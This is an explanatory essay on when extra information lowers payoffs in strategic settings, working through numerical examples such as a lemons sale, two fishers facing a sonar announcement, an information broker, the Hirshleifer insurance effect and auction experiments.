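# When more information makes strategic outcomes worse: from insurance markets to AI races

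## Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, and what changes when others respond

In economics and decision theory, the value of information is the difference an observation makes to how well someone can expect to do. For a person acting alone, free information never has negative value, since she can ignore it. This guarantee fails in a game, meaning any situation where one party's result depends on what others do. A player can end up worse off by learning something, and sometimes everyone does. Economists have worked out such cases for insurance, auctions and competing firms. Historians of the Cold War meet the same problem when they ask what each side should have let the other see. The problem now also arises in AI, where a developer that publishes what its systems can do informs its rivals as well as the public.

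*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), a paper about agents that refine their own values, gives the usual reason extra information can lower a player's expected payoff: it can draw an unfavourable response from an opponent. Someone who has no opponent does not face this risk.

### A grower and the weather

A fruit grower must choose today between picking early and waiting. Picking early brings in 60 whatever the weather. Waiting brings in 100 if the week stays dry and nothing if a storm comes, and the two are equally likely. The weather is the state, the unknown fact on which the result depends. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Waiting has an expected payoff of 50, so without more information the grower picks early and gets 60.

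Now suppose a local forecaster announces "dry" before 75% of dry weeks and 25% of stormy ones, and "storm" otherwise. The announcement is a signal, meaning an observation whose probability depends on the state. After "dry", the chance of a dry week is 75%, and waiting is worth 75. After "storm", the grower picks early and gets 60. Each announcement comes half the time, so her expected payoff is 67.5, and the signal has a value of 7.5.

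Her neighbour has a barometer with three readings. It reads high before 60% of dry weeks and 10% of stormy ones, middling before 30% of each, and low before 10% of dry weeks and 60% of stormy ones. The grower now waits only if the reading is high, when the chance of a dry week is six in seven. Her expected payoff rises from 60 to 69, so the value of the signal is 9.

The barometer is better for this decision and at least as good for every other decision anyone could base on the weather. Suppose the neighbour reads the barometer and calls out "dry" when the reading is high, "storm" when it is low, and whichever a coin toss picks when it is middling. Before a dry week, he calls "dry" with probability 60% plus half of 30%, which is 75%. Before a stormy week, the probability is 10% plus 15%, which is 25%. These are exactly the forecaster's frequencies, so the forecaster is no more useful than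 a neighbour who adds noise to the barometer reading. Statisticians call such a noisy copy a garbling. The probabilities come from QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, which uses the same pair of signals but does not include the fruit example.

### Blackwell's theorem

Under a general theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

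Free information cannot lower a lone decision-maker's expected payoff. Suppose signal N is a garbling of signal M, meaning M with noise added. A person who holds M can add the noise herself and then follow any rule for acting on N, including the best one. In each state, her simulated N has the same probabilities as the real one, so her actions and results do too. She can therefore expect to do at least as well as someone who holds N, and better if she finds a better use for M. Having no signal is the most extreme garbling, so the same argument shows that having M is at least as good as having no signal.

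The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if no amount of added noise turns M into N, then N is the better signal for some decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy half in general but the hard half only for problems with two states, and left open whether it held for more. The statisticians Sherman and Stein proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

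"For every decision problem" is a demanding standard, and in many pairs of signals, neither is better than the other for every decision. Suppose one instrument flashes before half of all dry weeks and never before a storm, while another flashes before half of all storms and never before a dry week. The grower can expect 70 with the first and 65 with the second. If early picking brought in only 40, she could expect 55 with the first and 60 with the second. Neither instrument is a noisy copy of the other, so which one is better depends on the decision.

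### The step that fails in a game

The proof assumes that the barometer changes nothing except the grower's own choice. Owning one doesn't affect the weather, but a buyer or a rival firm may well behave differently on learning that she has one.

The standard model of this goes back to John Harsanyi's 1967 work. Chance first picks the state, with probabilities that all players know. Each player then receives a signal, possibly an uninformative one. A strategy specifies an action for every signal the player might receive. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own, given their information. The information structure is the full description of which signals each player receives and what each knows about the others' signals. Because the players know this structure, they can shape their strategies around it, so a better signal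 for one player may change everyone's strategy.

A better-informed player in such a game can still add the noise and copy her old choices. But copying brings the old payoff only if the others also act as they did before. They have good reason not to, because they can see that she won't copy her old choices now that she does better by using the signal.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses a textbook duopoly to illustrate how information can hurt the firm that receives it. Suppose, for example, that two firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose output at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm makes 6, knowing that the second firm's best reply is 3. The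 price drops to 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the second earns 9. The second firm would do better if it could convince its rival that it will make 4 units whatever it sees. But once the rival has made 6, making 4 would earn the second firm 8 instead of 9, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat.

The problem, then, is commitment. Extra options can hurt a player in the same way as extra information, when others expect the player to use them. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, showed that gaining options and gaining information are formally equivalent. A better-informed player has more strategies to choose from, and conversely, enlarging a player's set of strategies is always equivalent to giving that player more information in some other game.

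### One sale, four information structures

A seller owns an item that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to him. It is worth 20% more to a buyer, so either 0 or 120. Trade never lowers the item's value, and on average it creates a gain of 10.

If neither knows the value, the seller expects 50 from keeping the item and the buyer expects 60 from having it, so both would accept any price in between. If they settle on the midpoint, 55, each expects to gain 5.

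Now suppose the seller has inspected the item, and the buyer knows this but not what the seller found. At any price below 100, the seller sells only if the item is worthless. At 100 or above, the seller always sells, but the item is worth only 60 on average to the buyer. The buyer would therefore lose on average at any positive price, whoever proposes it, so they don't trade and both gain 0. This is a simple case of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, that George Akerlof described in 1970.

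If the seller inspects the item without the buyer suspecting it, the price stays at 55. Half the time the item is worthless, and the seller gains 55 by selling it. The other half it is valuable, and he finds an excuse to keep it. On average, he gains 27.5 and the buyer loses 27.5. Their combined gain falls from 10 to zero because the valuable item no longer goes to the buyer, who values it more than the seller does.

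If both the buyer and the seller see the value, a worthless item brings neither any gain, and a valuable one sells for, say, 110, for a gain of 10 each. The item is valuable half the time, so each can expect to gain 5.

| What the players know | What happens | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Value of the information to seller and buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the value | Sale at 55 | 5 | 5 | (baseline) |
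| Both know it (public) | Sale at 110 if valuable | 5 | 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Seller knows, buyer knows that he knows (private) | No sale | 0 | 0 | −5 and −5 |
| Seller knows, buyer suspects nothing (secret) | Sale at 55 if worthless | 27.5 | −27.5 | +22.5 and −32.5 |

The labels in the table follow definitions that Teneketzis and Castanon (1987) set out for a different game in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*. Information is public if everyone has it and everyone knows that everyone has it. It is private if one player has it and the others know that he does but don't know its content. It is secret if one player has it, the others don't suspect that he does, and he knows that they don't. The seller learns the same fact in the last three rows, but it is worth 0, −5 or +22.5 to him depending on what the buyer knows about it.

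In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu found the same ordering in an abstract two-player game. One player gets a payoff of 2 when neither player knows the state, 1 when she knows it and her opponent knows she does, and 3 when she knows it and her opponent wrongly believes she doesn't. If she could choose beforehand between the first two versions, she would choose the one in which neither player knows the state.

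Whether trade collapses depends heavily on the numbers. If the valuable item were worth 220 to the buyer instead of 120, he would expect 110 from a seller who always sells, and the two could trade at 105 even though the seller knows what he is selling. If neither knew, the midpoint price would be 80 and each would gain 30. When the seller knows, no price under 100 is possible, and at 105 he gains 55 and the buyer 5, so private information benefits the seller. *Information and the Market for Lemons* (Levin, 2001) shows more generally that trade can rise or fall when sellers are better informed, because buyers become more wary, which lowers demand, but sellers may also change what they offer. Making the seller's private information public, however, always improves trade in Levin's model if market demand slopes downward. In the original sale, it raises each party's gain from 0 back to 5.

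The ability to commit also changes the result. If the seller signs a binding contract at 55 before he looks inside, his inspection harms no one, because he can no longer act on it. Kartik and Zhong (2026), in *Lemonade from lemons*, study the sale of a single object under every possible information structure, with the seller posting the price. They find that extra information can hurt the seller only because she cannot commit in advance to how her price will depend on what she learns. In their model, as in the table, the parties can realise the whole gain from trade when both know the value or when neither does, but trade may break down completely when only one side knows.

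One weakness of all such comparisons is that games often have several equilibria. The uninformed parties could have settled on a price of 51 or 59 instead of 55, which would change the value of the seller's information. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that there is no neutral way to choose which equilibria to compare before and after the information changes, so they follow a single equilibrium while changing the information by a tiny amount. They prove that, even by this measure, every game can generically have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts in advance which features of the game may change. The problem is mild in the sale, because at any price strictly between 50 and 60 both parties lose something when trade collapses.

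### Information that others do not know about

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the method that produces the −5 in the table. That method compares the equilibria of two different games, one with an ignorant seller and one with an informed seller, where the buyer knows which game he is in. Neyman argued for comparing the two situations within a single larger game of incomplete information. He proved that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

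We can test this with the sale. Suppose the seller has had a chance to inspect the item with probability *e*. The buyer knows *e* but never learns whether the inspection took place. At a price of 55, a seller who has not looked gains 5 on average, and one who has looked gains 27.5. For any fixed *e* at which trade continues, the seller does better by looking. Blackwell's argument still applies because the buyer behaves the same way in both cases, so an informed seller can copy an uninformed one and get the same gain.

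The harm comes from a rise in *e*. At a price of 55, the buyer gains 5 on average from an ignorant seller and loses 27.5 on average to an informed one, so he breaks even when *e* is 2/13, or about 15%. Above that, the price must fall. An ignorant seller won't accept less than 50, and at 50 the buyer gains 10 from an ignorant seller and loses 25 to an informed one, so he breaks even when *e* is 2/7, or about 29%. Above 29% there is no trade, so even a seller who has never looked inside the box loses his sale.

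Neyman's theorem and the −5 are both correct, but they apply to different decisions. A player who can take a quick look that nobody will ever hear about should take it, but one deciding whether to become someone others expect to be informed has to consider how they will respond. Most decisions about disclosure, inspection and intelligence are at least partly of the second kind, since they change what other people believe about who knows what.

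Even the claim about secret information assumes a player who assigns a single probability to each state and maximises expected payoff. Liu considers players who work with a range of probabilities and judge each action by its worst case within that range. A new observation can widen the range, an effect known as dilation, and information can then have negative value even when the opponent knows nothing about it. Harsanyi's framework also assumes that all players know one another's starting probabilities. Teneketzis and Castanon dropped this assumption and studied two players with different probabilities, each of whom wrongly assumes that the other shares his own. In their symmetric game, private information can hurt the player who has it and help the one who doesn't, a result they say the standard model excludes for that game.

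### Paying to be seen not to know

A player for whom information has a negative value would pay to avoid it and to have others see him avoid it. If the buyer assumes that the seller has inspected the item, the seller gains 0. If the seller can prove that he hasn't, he gains 5, so the proof is worth up to 5 to him. He might prove it by having a third party seal the item in a box before he receives it. Choosing not to look doesn't help him while the buyer still puts the chance that he looked above 29%. The buyer also gains 5 when the seller is visibly ignorant, and might offer to share the cost of the seal. The teaching site Game Theory 101 explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible, and that a player who acquires private information may lose that credibility and face conflict instead.

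There is some laboratory evidence that people earn more when they know less about each other. Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, ran first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In theory, bidders who value the object equally, and all know it, bid its full value and earn nothing. When they don't know each other's valuations, they should bid less and keep some profit. The participants who lacked this information did earn more than those who had it.

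In two kinds of game, extra information cannot hurt the players who receive it. The first is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff against anything the opponent might do, and this guarantee still holds when new information arrives, because the player can ignore it and play the old strategy. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, extended an earlier result by Pęski to show that this holds very broadly, including for games with infinitely many possible signals and actions. The second is a team game, where all the players want the same thing. If they can agree on the best joint plan, they can also agree to ignore any information that would interfere with it.

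In most dealings between people, firms and states, interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and more information can help or hurt either side. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, collected examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who doesn't, or leaves both worse off.

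## A cooperation game that public information destroys

Of the examples Bassan and colleagues collected, the most counterintuitive are those in which information leaves every player worse off. A game with only two states and three actions can have this result.

### Two fishers and a shoal

Two fishers share a lake and have agreed to limit their catch, but nobody enforces the agreement. A fisher who wants to break it can go out at night and net either the north end or the south end. The shoal is at only one end this season, with equal probability, and its location is the state of the game.

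If both fishers keep to the agreement, each earns 3. A fisher who poaches at the right end while the other cooperates earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both poach at the right end, each earns 1. Poaching at the wrong end catches nothing and tears the net, for a payoff of −4. It doesn't hurt the other fisher, who earns what he would have against a cooperator. The table gives one fisher's payoff for every combination.

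| | Other cooperates | Other poaches at the right end | Other poaches at the wrong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Poach at the right end | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Poach at the wrong end | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose neither fisher knows where the shoal is. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3, while poaching at either end earns 4 half the time and −4 the other half, averaging 0. Against someone who poaches in the north, cooperating earns 1.5 on average, because half the time the poacher has gone to the wrong end. Also poaching in the north earns −1.5 on average, and poaching in the south earns 0. Cooperating is therefore best whatever the other fisher does, so both cooperate and earn 3 each without needing trust or threats.

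Now suppose a radio station with sonar announces where the shoal is. Nobody will poach at the wrong end, so each fisher chooses between cooperating and poaching at the right end. Poaching earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a poacher, so both poach and each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The announcement has a value of −2 to each fisher.

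Before the announcement, the risk of a torn net deterred both fishers from poaching. The risk did not need to be so large. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between ignorant fishers as long as poaching at the wrong end has a payoff below 2, because the average of that payoff and 4 is then less than 3. With a payoff of −4, it is the only equilibrium. The game has exactly one equilibrium before the announcement and one after it, so there is no difficulty in choosing which equilibria to compare. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that the value of information can be negative even in such cases.

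As in the sale of the uninspected item, information does harm because the players cannot commit. If the fishers could sign an enforceable contract, each would earn 3 with or without the announcement. They also play the game only once. If they met every season, observing each other could help them sustain cooperation.

### Why both fishers would buy the sonar

Suppose only one fisher learns which end the shoal is at. He poaches there and earns 4. The other fisher does best by cooperating, which earns him 0, because poaching at a random end would earn him −1.5 on average.

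The ignorant fisher would cooperate whether or not he suspected that the other knew more, so private and secret information both raise the informed fisher's payoff by 1 and lower the other's by 3. In the sale, by contrast, the seller gained from secret information and lost from private information.

If each fisher can decide whether to learn the location, they face the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

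| | Other stays ignorant | Other learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stay ignorant | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Learn | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma on the lake, so acquiring the information is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Learning raises a fisher's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other stays ignorant and from 0 to 1 if the other learns. Both therefore learn, so their combined earnings fall from 6 to 2.

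As Neyman's theorem implies, a fisher's own learning never hurts him. It always raises his payoff by 1, while the other fisher's learning always lowers it by 3. A fisher therefore gains nothing by visibly refusing to look, whereas the seller could gain by leaving his item in a sealed box. The fishers need an arrangement that binds them both. Each would pay up to 2 for an effective ban on sonar. A price above 1 for sonar would also work, because neither fisher would buy it and both would keep earning 3.

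*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) gives an example with the same pattern but a continuous choice. Two teams each pick a number, and each team's loss grows with the distance of its pick from a hidden number between 0 and 1 and from the other team's pick. If one team picks the hidden number exactly, the other loses an additional 2. When nobody knows the number, both teams pick one half, and each has an expected loss of one sixth. When everyone sees the number, neither team has any reason to miss it, so both pick it and each loses 2.

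### A forecast that is only partly right

Suppose the radio station's forecast is sometimes wrong and names the right end with probability *q*. If the other fisher cooperates, poaching where the forecast points earns 4 with probability *q* and −4 otherwise, for an average of 8*q* − 4. This exceeds the 3 earned by cooperating only if *q* is above 7/8. If the other fisher poaches where the forecast points, doing the same earns 5*q* − 4 on average and cooperating earns 3 − 3*q*, so poaching is again better only if *q* is above 7/8.

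A public forecast that is right 80% of the time therefore does no harm. Poaching would earn 2.4 against a cooperator, so both fishers ignore the forecast and earn 3. If it is right 90% of the time, both poach, and each earns only 0.5, because one time in ten they both tear their nets. With a perfect forecast, each would earn 1. The value of the forecast is zero up to an accuracy of 87.5%, then drops abruptly to about −2.6, and climbs back to −2 as the accuracy approaches 100%. Testing small improvements at low accuracy would not reveal the harm.

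### Games in which more information is safe

In a zero-sum game, information cannot hurt a player who is the only one to receive it, but public information can hurt one side. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a small example, which we can restate with a patrol and a smuggler. Each chooses the coast road or the hill road, and the patrol catches the smuggler if they choose the same one. But on half of all nights, fog covers the hill road, and a smuggler who takes it always gets through.

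If neither side knows about the fog, the patrol does best to guard the coast road a third of the time, and it catches the smuggler a third of the time. If both know, the smuggler safely takes the hill road in fog, and the patrol catches him half the time on clear nights, so its overall success rate falls to a quarter. If only the patrol knows, it can guard the coast road in fog and the hill road on clear nights, and it catches the smuggler half the time whichever road he takes.

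The argument from guaranteed payoffs rules out harm to the patrol only while the smuggler's strategies stay the same. A public announcement gives the smuggler new strategies, so the patrol may no longer be able to guarantee its old success rate. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that public information can have almost any effect in zero-sum games. As the information becomes more precise, it can help a player, then hurt the same player, then help again.

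Bassan and colleagues point out that even private information is safe only if the players also start with the same beliefs about the state. A player can have reason to refuse information if those beliefs differ even slightly, or if the players' interests are not quite strictly opposed.

Another practical worry is that people may be unable to keep from using what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested this in the laboratory with zero-sum games of one to five rounds. In one game, the computer picked one of two payoff tables at random and used it in every round. A player who knew the table could expect 5 in a single round, against 2.5 if neither player knew, but his choice revealed the table to his opponent. If he used his knowledge at once against an alert opponent, he would earn an average of 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards.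 Over five rounds, that is 1 per round, less than if neither player had known the table. An earlier experiment by Nick Feltovich had found that informed players used their information too freely in a two-round version. Jacquemet and Koessler's subjects also failed to hide their information completely when they should have, yet information never had a negative value in the data.

Games of common interest, where all players receive the same payoff, are safe for a different reason, but only if the players can coordinate. For example, two colleagues share the earnings from a project, and each chooses either new or old software. They earn 4 each if both use the new software and 1 each if both use the old. If they choose differently, they earn 3 each in weeks when their files convert and 0 in weeks when the files don't. The two kinds of week are equally likely.

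When the two colleagues don't know which kind of week it is, each does best with the new software whatever the other does. Each earns 4 instead of 1.5 by using it if the other does too, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. So both use it and earn 4. But if they learn that the files won't convert this week, there is a second equilibrium in which both use the old software, because each would earn 0 instead of 1 by switching alone. If they do this in the bad weeks, their average earnings fall from 4 to 2.5. A short conversation beforehand would let them agree on the new software, since neither has any reason to mislead the other.

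*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) sets this problem aside by comparing information structures on the best payoff the players can reach under each. In the paper's games, signals inform the players about the state and can also help them coordinate their actions.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identified a wider class of games in which everyone can benefit from more information. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other possible outcome gives somebody more and nobody less. Most games have many such outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. Bassan and colleagues consider games in which, once the players have the better information, only one combination of payoffs is Pareto-efficient, so every player prefers it. They prove that an equilibrium produces these payoffs, and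 that no equilibrium with coarser information gives anyone more.

Players with more information can still do anything they could do with less, so the outcome they all like best is at least as good as any they could reach before. Nobody will deviate from it, because it already gives each of them the most they could get.

The fishers fall outside this class, because once they know where the shoal is, each would most like to earn 4 while the other earns 0. But changing one payoff brings them into it. Suppose two boats at the correct end can drive the shoal into their nets together, so that each earns 5 instead of 1. Fishers who don't know where the shoal is still cooperate and earn 3 each, because guessing alone remains too risky. Informed fishers both go to the correct end and earn 5, the best possible result for each. The announcement now raises each fisher's earnings by 2, whereas in the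 original game it lowered them by 2.

The two colleagues' game also belongs to this class, since 4 each is the best result for both. The theorem guarantees that this outcome is an equilibrium, but the colleagues may still end up in a worse equilibrium.

Bassan and colleagues also show that their condition is necessary in a certain sense. For any set of possible payoffs (technically, a convex polyhedron) in which the players have no single shared favourite, one can construct a game where some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. So unless the players all want the same outcome, ruling out harm requires knowing how their actions lead to payoffs, as well as which payoffs are possible.

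### An outsider who knows the state

The sonar operator might be an outsider who does not fish. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study such an outsider, called the maven, who has information that matters to the players but takes no part in their game. The paper defines the inducible set as all the outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and uses this set to calculate what the maven's information is worth.

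On the lake, the maven can bring about any of four results by choosing which fishers to tell. Telling neither gives them 3 each, telling both gives them 1 each, and telling only one gives that fisher 4 and the other 0. Each case has only one equilibrium, so the maven can be sure of the result.

This control is worth more than the information is to either fisher. A fisher would pay at most 1 for the location, whether or not his rival knew it, if his purchase didn't change what his rival knew. But a maven who says "buy this or I will give it to the other fisher" can charge up to 4, the difference between the fisher's payoff when only he knows the location and his payoff when only his rival does.

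The maven can earn still more by charging the fishers to withhold the location. Suppose the maven asks each fisher for 2.90 and can commit to these terms. If both pay, neither learns the location. If only one pays, only he learns it. If neither pays, both learn it. If his rival pays, a fisher keeps 0.10 by paying and gets 0 by refusing. If his rival refuses, he keeps 1.10 by paying and gets 1 by refusing. Both therefore pay, and the maven collects 5.80 without telling either of them anything. Each fisher keeps only 0.10, although they cooperate just as they did when no one knew where the shoal was.

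The maven in this example can speak to one fisher privately. An outsider who can speak only in public may still inform one player and not another, because people combine an announcement with what they already know. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with two rock bands that must each choose to play today or tomorrow, when a storm will hit on one of the two days. If both bands play on the dry day, each makes $1 million. If they play on different days, the one that plays on the dry day makes $2.6 million and the other loses $100,000.

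When both bands know the forecast, both choose the dry day and make $1 million each. If only the first band knows, the second may as well toss a coin. The first band then makes $1.8 million on average and the second $450,000. The second band would rather know, but together they make $2.25 million instead of $2 million, because half the time they avoid splitting the same crowd.

In the example, the first band has a clue that it cannot interpret on its own. One forecaster can announce a fact that lets the first band interpret its clue. If the second band is unsure about the weather, the announcement leaves it just as unsure. Everyone hears the announcement, but only the first band learns from it when the storm will come. Whether information is public in its effects therefore depends on what listeners already knew, as well as on who hears it.

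### The perfectly informed player who earns less

In some games, a player who knows everything about the state earns less than one who knows very little. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, give an example with two investors. If both invest in a project, each earns its value. An investor who goes in alone earns the value minus 1, and staying out pays 0. The value is equally likely to be −1, 0.8 or 2. (Awaya and Krishna allow any middle value between one half and 1.)

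One investor, the insider, knows the value exactly. The other, the outsider, receives only a good or bad signal. The signal is always bad when the value is −1, good half the time when it is 0.8, and always good when it is 2.

The insider stays out when the value is −1 and invests when it is 2, whatever he expects the outsider to do. After a bad signal, the outsider stays out because there is a two-thirds chance that the value is −1, in which case she would be investing alone. After a good signal, she invests because there is a two-thirds chance that the value is 2. So when the value is 0.8, the insider knows that she will invest with probability one half. Investing earns him 0.8 if she does and −0.2 if she doesn't, an average of 0.3, so he invests.

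When the value is 0.8, the outsider does better than the insider. She invests half the time, and the insider always invests when she does. The other half of the time she stays out and loses nothing, so she averages 0.4. The two investors earn the same at the other two values, so over all three she averages 0.80 and he averages about 0.77.

The insider knows everything about the project, but at the one value where the outsider's choice matters to him, he cannot predict it. She is unsure of the value but can predict his choice well. Awaya and Krishna call her uncertainty fundamental and his strategic. They prove that the result also holds when the value can be any number and follows a bell curve, if the curve is wide enough and the outsider's signal switches sharply from bad to good at a value between one half and 1. If it switches at a value below one half, the insider earns more.

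The insider still benefits from his information, even though the outsider earns slightly more. Awaya and Krishna stress that their result compares two players in the same game, whereas the value of information compares one player's payoff with and without it. If the insider knew nothing, he would always invest, and the outsider would act exactly as before. The insider would then lose 2 whenever the value was −1, and his average payoff would be only 0.1, about 0.67 less than he earns with the information.

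He would do better if he saw her signal instead of the project's value. He would then invest exactly when she did and earn 0.80, the same as she does. Her signal would give him less information about the project than he has now, but it would let him predict her decision.

### Whether people turn down harmful information

Jamison and Karlan designed their auction experiment to test whether information about a rival lowers profits and whether people expect it to. They recruited 124 subjects at the University of California, Berkeley. The subjects first answered questions that measured their attitudes to risk and to ambiguity, which is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Most then stayed for the auctions, which produced data on 105 people.

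Each subject bid in ten auctions, each against a new opponent. The two valuations were usually close, for example 65 and 63, or 71 and 75. In one version of the game, both bidders saw both valuations, while in the other, each saw only their own. Subjects didn't know the range from which the valuations came, and they didn't learn the results of earlier bids.

Subjects who saw their rival's valuation made an average profit of 5.91, compared with 8.04 for those who didn't. The gap was there from the start and remained in the last round, when the averages were 4.08 and 9.73.

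Before bidding, each subject said which version they preferred and how much it was worth to them, up to $10. The computer then assigned the versions at random. Subjects who got their choice paid the amount they had named, and the others received it as compensation, so they had a reason to answer carefully. Jamison and Karlan report that about half preferred the harmful information, but their results table shows that 72 of the 105 subjects, or 69%, did. "About half" fits their earlier version of the experiment in Durban, South Africa, where 116 of 246 students, or 47%, chose it.

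Jamison and Karlan's explanation is that people who dislike ambiguity want to know the rival's valuation even if it costs them money. In the Berkeley data, the subjects most averse to ambiguity were 38 percentage points more likely to choose the information than those who showed no aversion. But half of the subjects who showed no aversion also chose it, and ambiguity aversion accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in choices. Subjects who tended to bid in round numbers also preferred the information, and Jamison and Karlan suggest that some people may want to think less.

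Subjects got no feedback, so they could not find out that the information was costing them money, which limits how far the results apply to real markets. Bidders are also better off without the information only under certain conditions. If the valuations are independent and everyone knows the range they come from, standard theory predicts equal profits in both versions. A bidder who values the object far more than the rival does may want to know that.

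In Durban, students bid repeatedly and could then switch versions. In the first stage, they earned only about 1.2 rand more per auction, or 1.5% of the average bid, when they couldn't see the valuations. This advantage disappeared in the second stage. Jamison and Karlan suggest that students who had seen the valuations remembered how close they were and kept bidding high after the information was gone. If so, withholding information from people who have already learned the general pattern may do little good.

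Later experiments gave subjects a clearer strategic reason to avoid information. In *Do people make strategic commitments?*, two players bargained over a sum of money. One made a demand, and the other could commit beforehand not to see it. Seeing the demand weakens the second player, who, if the first has asked for nearly everything, can only take what is left or get nothing. Subjects learned to avoid the information, but only after a long time.

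*Strategic commitment to forgo information* (Kandel, Mugerman and Winter, 2025) found that participants showed more foresight. They were paired and shown two possible games. Each then chose whether to learn, at no cost, which one they would play, and their partner learned of this choice before the game began. Some pairs of games involved common interests, some conflicting interests, and some one of each. Participants gave up the information in patterns consistent with rational play, and they understood that doing so could make their partner more cooperative. In Jamison and Karlan's auctions, the rival did not learn that a subject had chosen ignorance. People may see the benefit of ignorance more easily when someone else observes them choosing it.

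## Insurance that disappears when the outcome is known early

In the fishers' game, the announcement did harm by tempting each player to cheat the other. Even when nobody cheats, an announcement can leave everyone worse off if it comes before people have had time to insure themselves.

Two farmers each have a crop that will be worth 100 at harvest if it survives. A hailstorm will destroy one of the crops, and each is equally likely to be hit. The farmers are risk-averse, and each one's utility is the square root of what he consumes, so 100 gives him a utility of 10, 50 gives about 7.07, and nothing gives 0. Without insurance, each has an expected utility of 5, the same as he would get from a certain 25, although his crop is worth 50 on average.

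If the farmers agree before the storm to share whatever survives, each consumes 50 and has a utility of 7.07. But if a forecaster announces before they sign the agreement which crop the hail will destroy, the farmer whose crop is safe no longer wants to share it, and the other has nothing to offer in return. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is therefore only 5, equivalent to consuming 25 for certain, which is half of what he would have had by sharing.

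Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the future before they trade. In this example, each farmer would pay up to 25. The effect matters to regulators deciding whether to publish bank stress tests.

A less accurate forecast does less damage. Suppose the forecaster names the right farmer 75% of the time. The farmers can still buy insurance, but its fair price now depends on the forecast. The farmer named in the forecast must pay 75 to receive 100 if hail strikes, and the other must pay 25. Both buy full cover, so the named farmer ends up with 25 and the other with 75, wherever the hail falls. The insurance protects them from the hail but leaves them with the risk of being named. Before hearing the forecast, each farmer values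 these prospects the same as a guaranteed 46.7, compared with 50 if there were no forecast. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 40. The fishers could safely ignore a forecast that was right less than 87.5% of the time, but any forecast that is right more than 50% of the time does the farmers some harm.

### What one person gains and what society gains

Hirshleifer's main subject was the difference between what information is worth to one person and what it is worth to society. He distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather. Discovery is knowledge that would stay hidden without human effort, such as whether a certain alloy is possible.

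In his numerical example of foreknowledge, many identical people each have 100 units of corn this year. Next year, each will have 200 units if the harvest is good (a 60% chance) or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims, which are promises to deliver corn only after a good harvest or only after a bad one. Since everyone is in the same position, no one trades in equilibrium. The equilibrium price of a claim on one unit is 0.3 units of this year's corn for delivery after a good harvest and 0.5 for delivery after a bad one.

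Suppose one person learns that the harvest will be good. He sells his 80 bad-harvest claims, which only he knows are worthless, for 40 units of corn. He uses the corn to buy 133 more good-harvest claims, so he will have 333 units next year instead of 200. He can do better still by putting all his wealth into good-harvest claims and then publishing what he knows. The price of these claims then rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and he can consume 167 units this year and 333 next year. Hirshleifer called his knowledge private information, but it is secret in the sense used for the sale of the uninspected item, because prices don't react to his having it.

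If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, prices change at once. Nobody can sell a worthless claim, so each person ends up with the same corn as before and the information is useless. If only one person learns it, he can gain a lot, but his whole gain comes from the people who trade with him, so the community gains nothing. Public information does harm when people's endowments differ, as the farmers' do, because it makes some people richer and others poorer before they can insure.

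Public information has social value when people can use it to decide what to produce. Suppose each person can invest one unit of corn to get 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose in advance whether to receive them after a good harvest or after a bad one. At the original prices, everyone invests for a bad harvest, because claims to corn in that case are worth more. If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, they all switch to investing for a good one, and each gets 2.5 more units. But if only one person knows, he still invests for a bad harvest, since he can sell those claims at 0.5 each. He profits from his knowledge, but it doesn't improve what he produces unless he publishes it.

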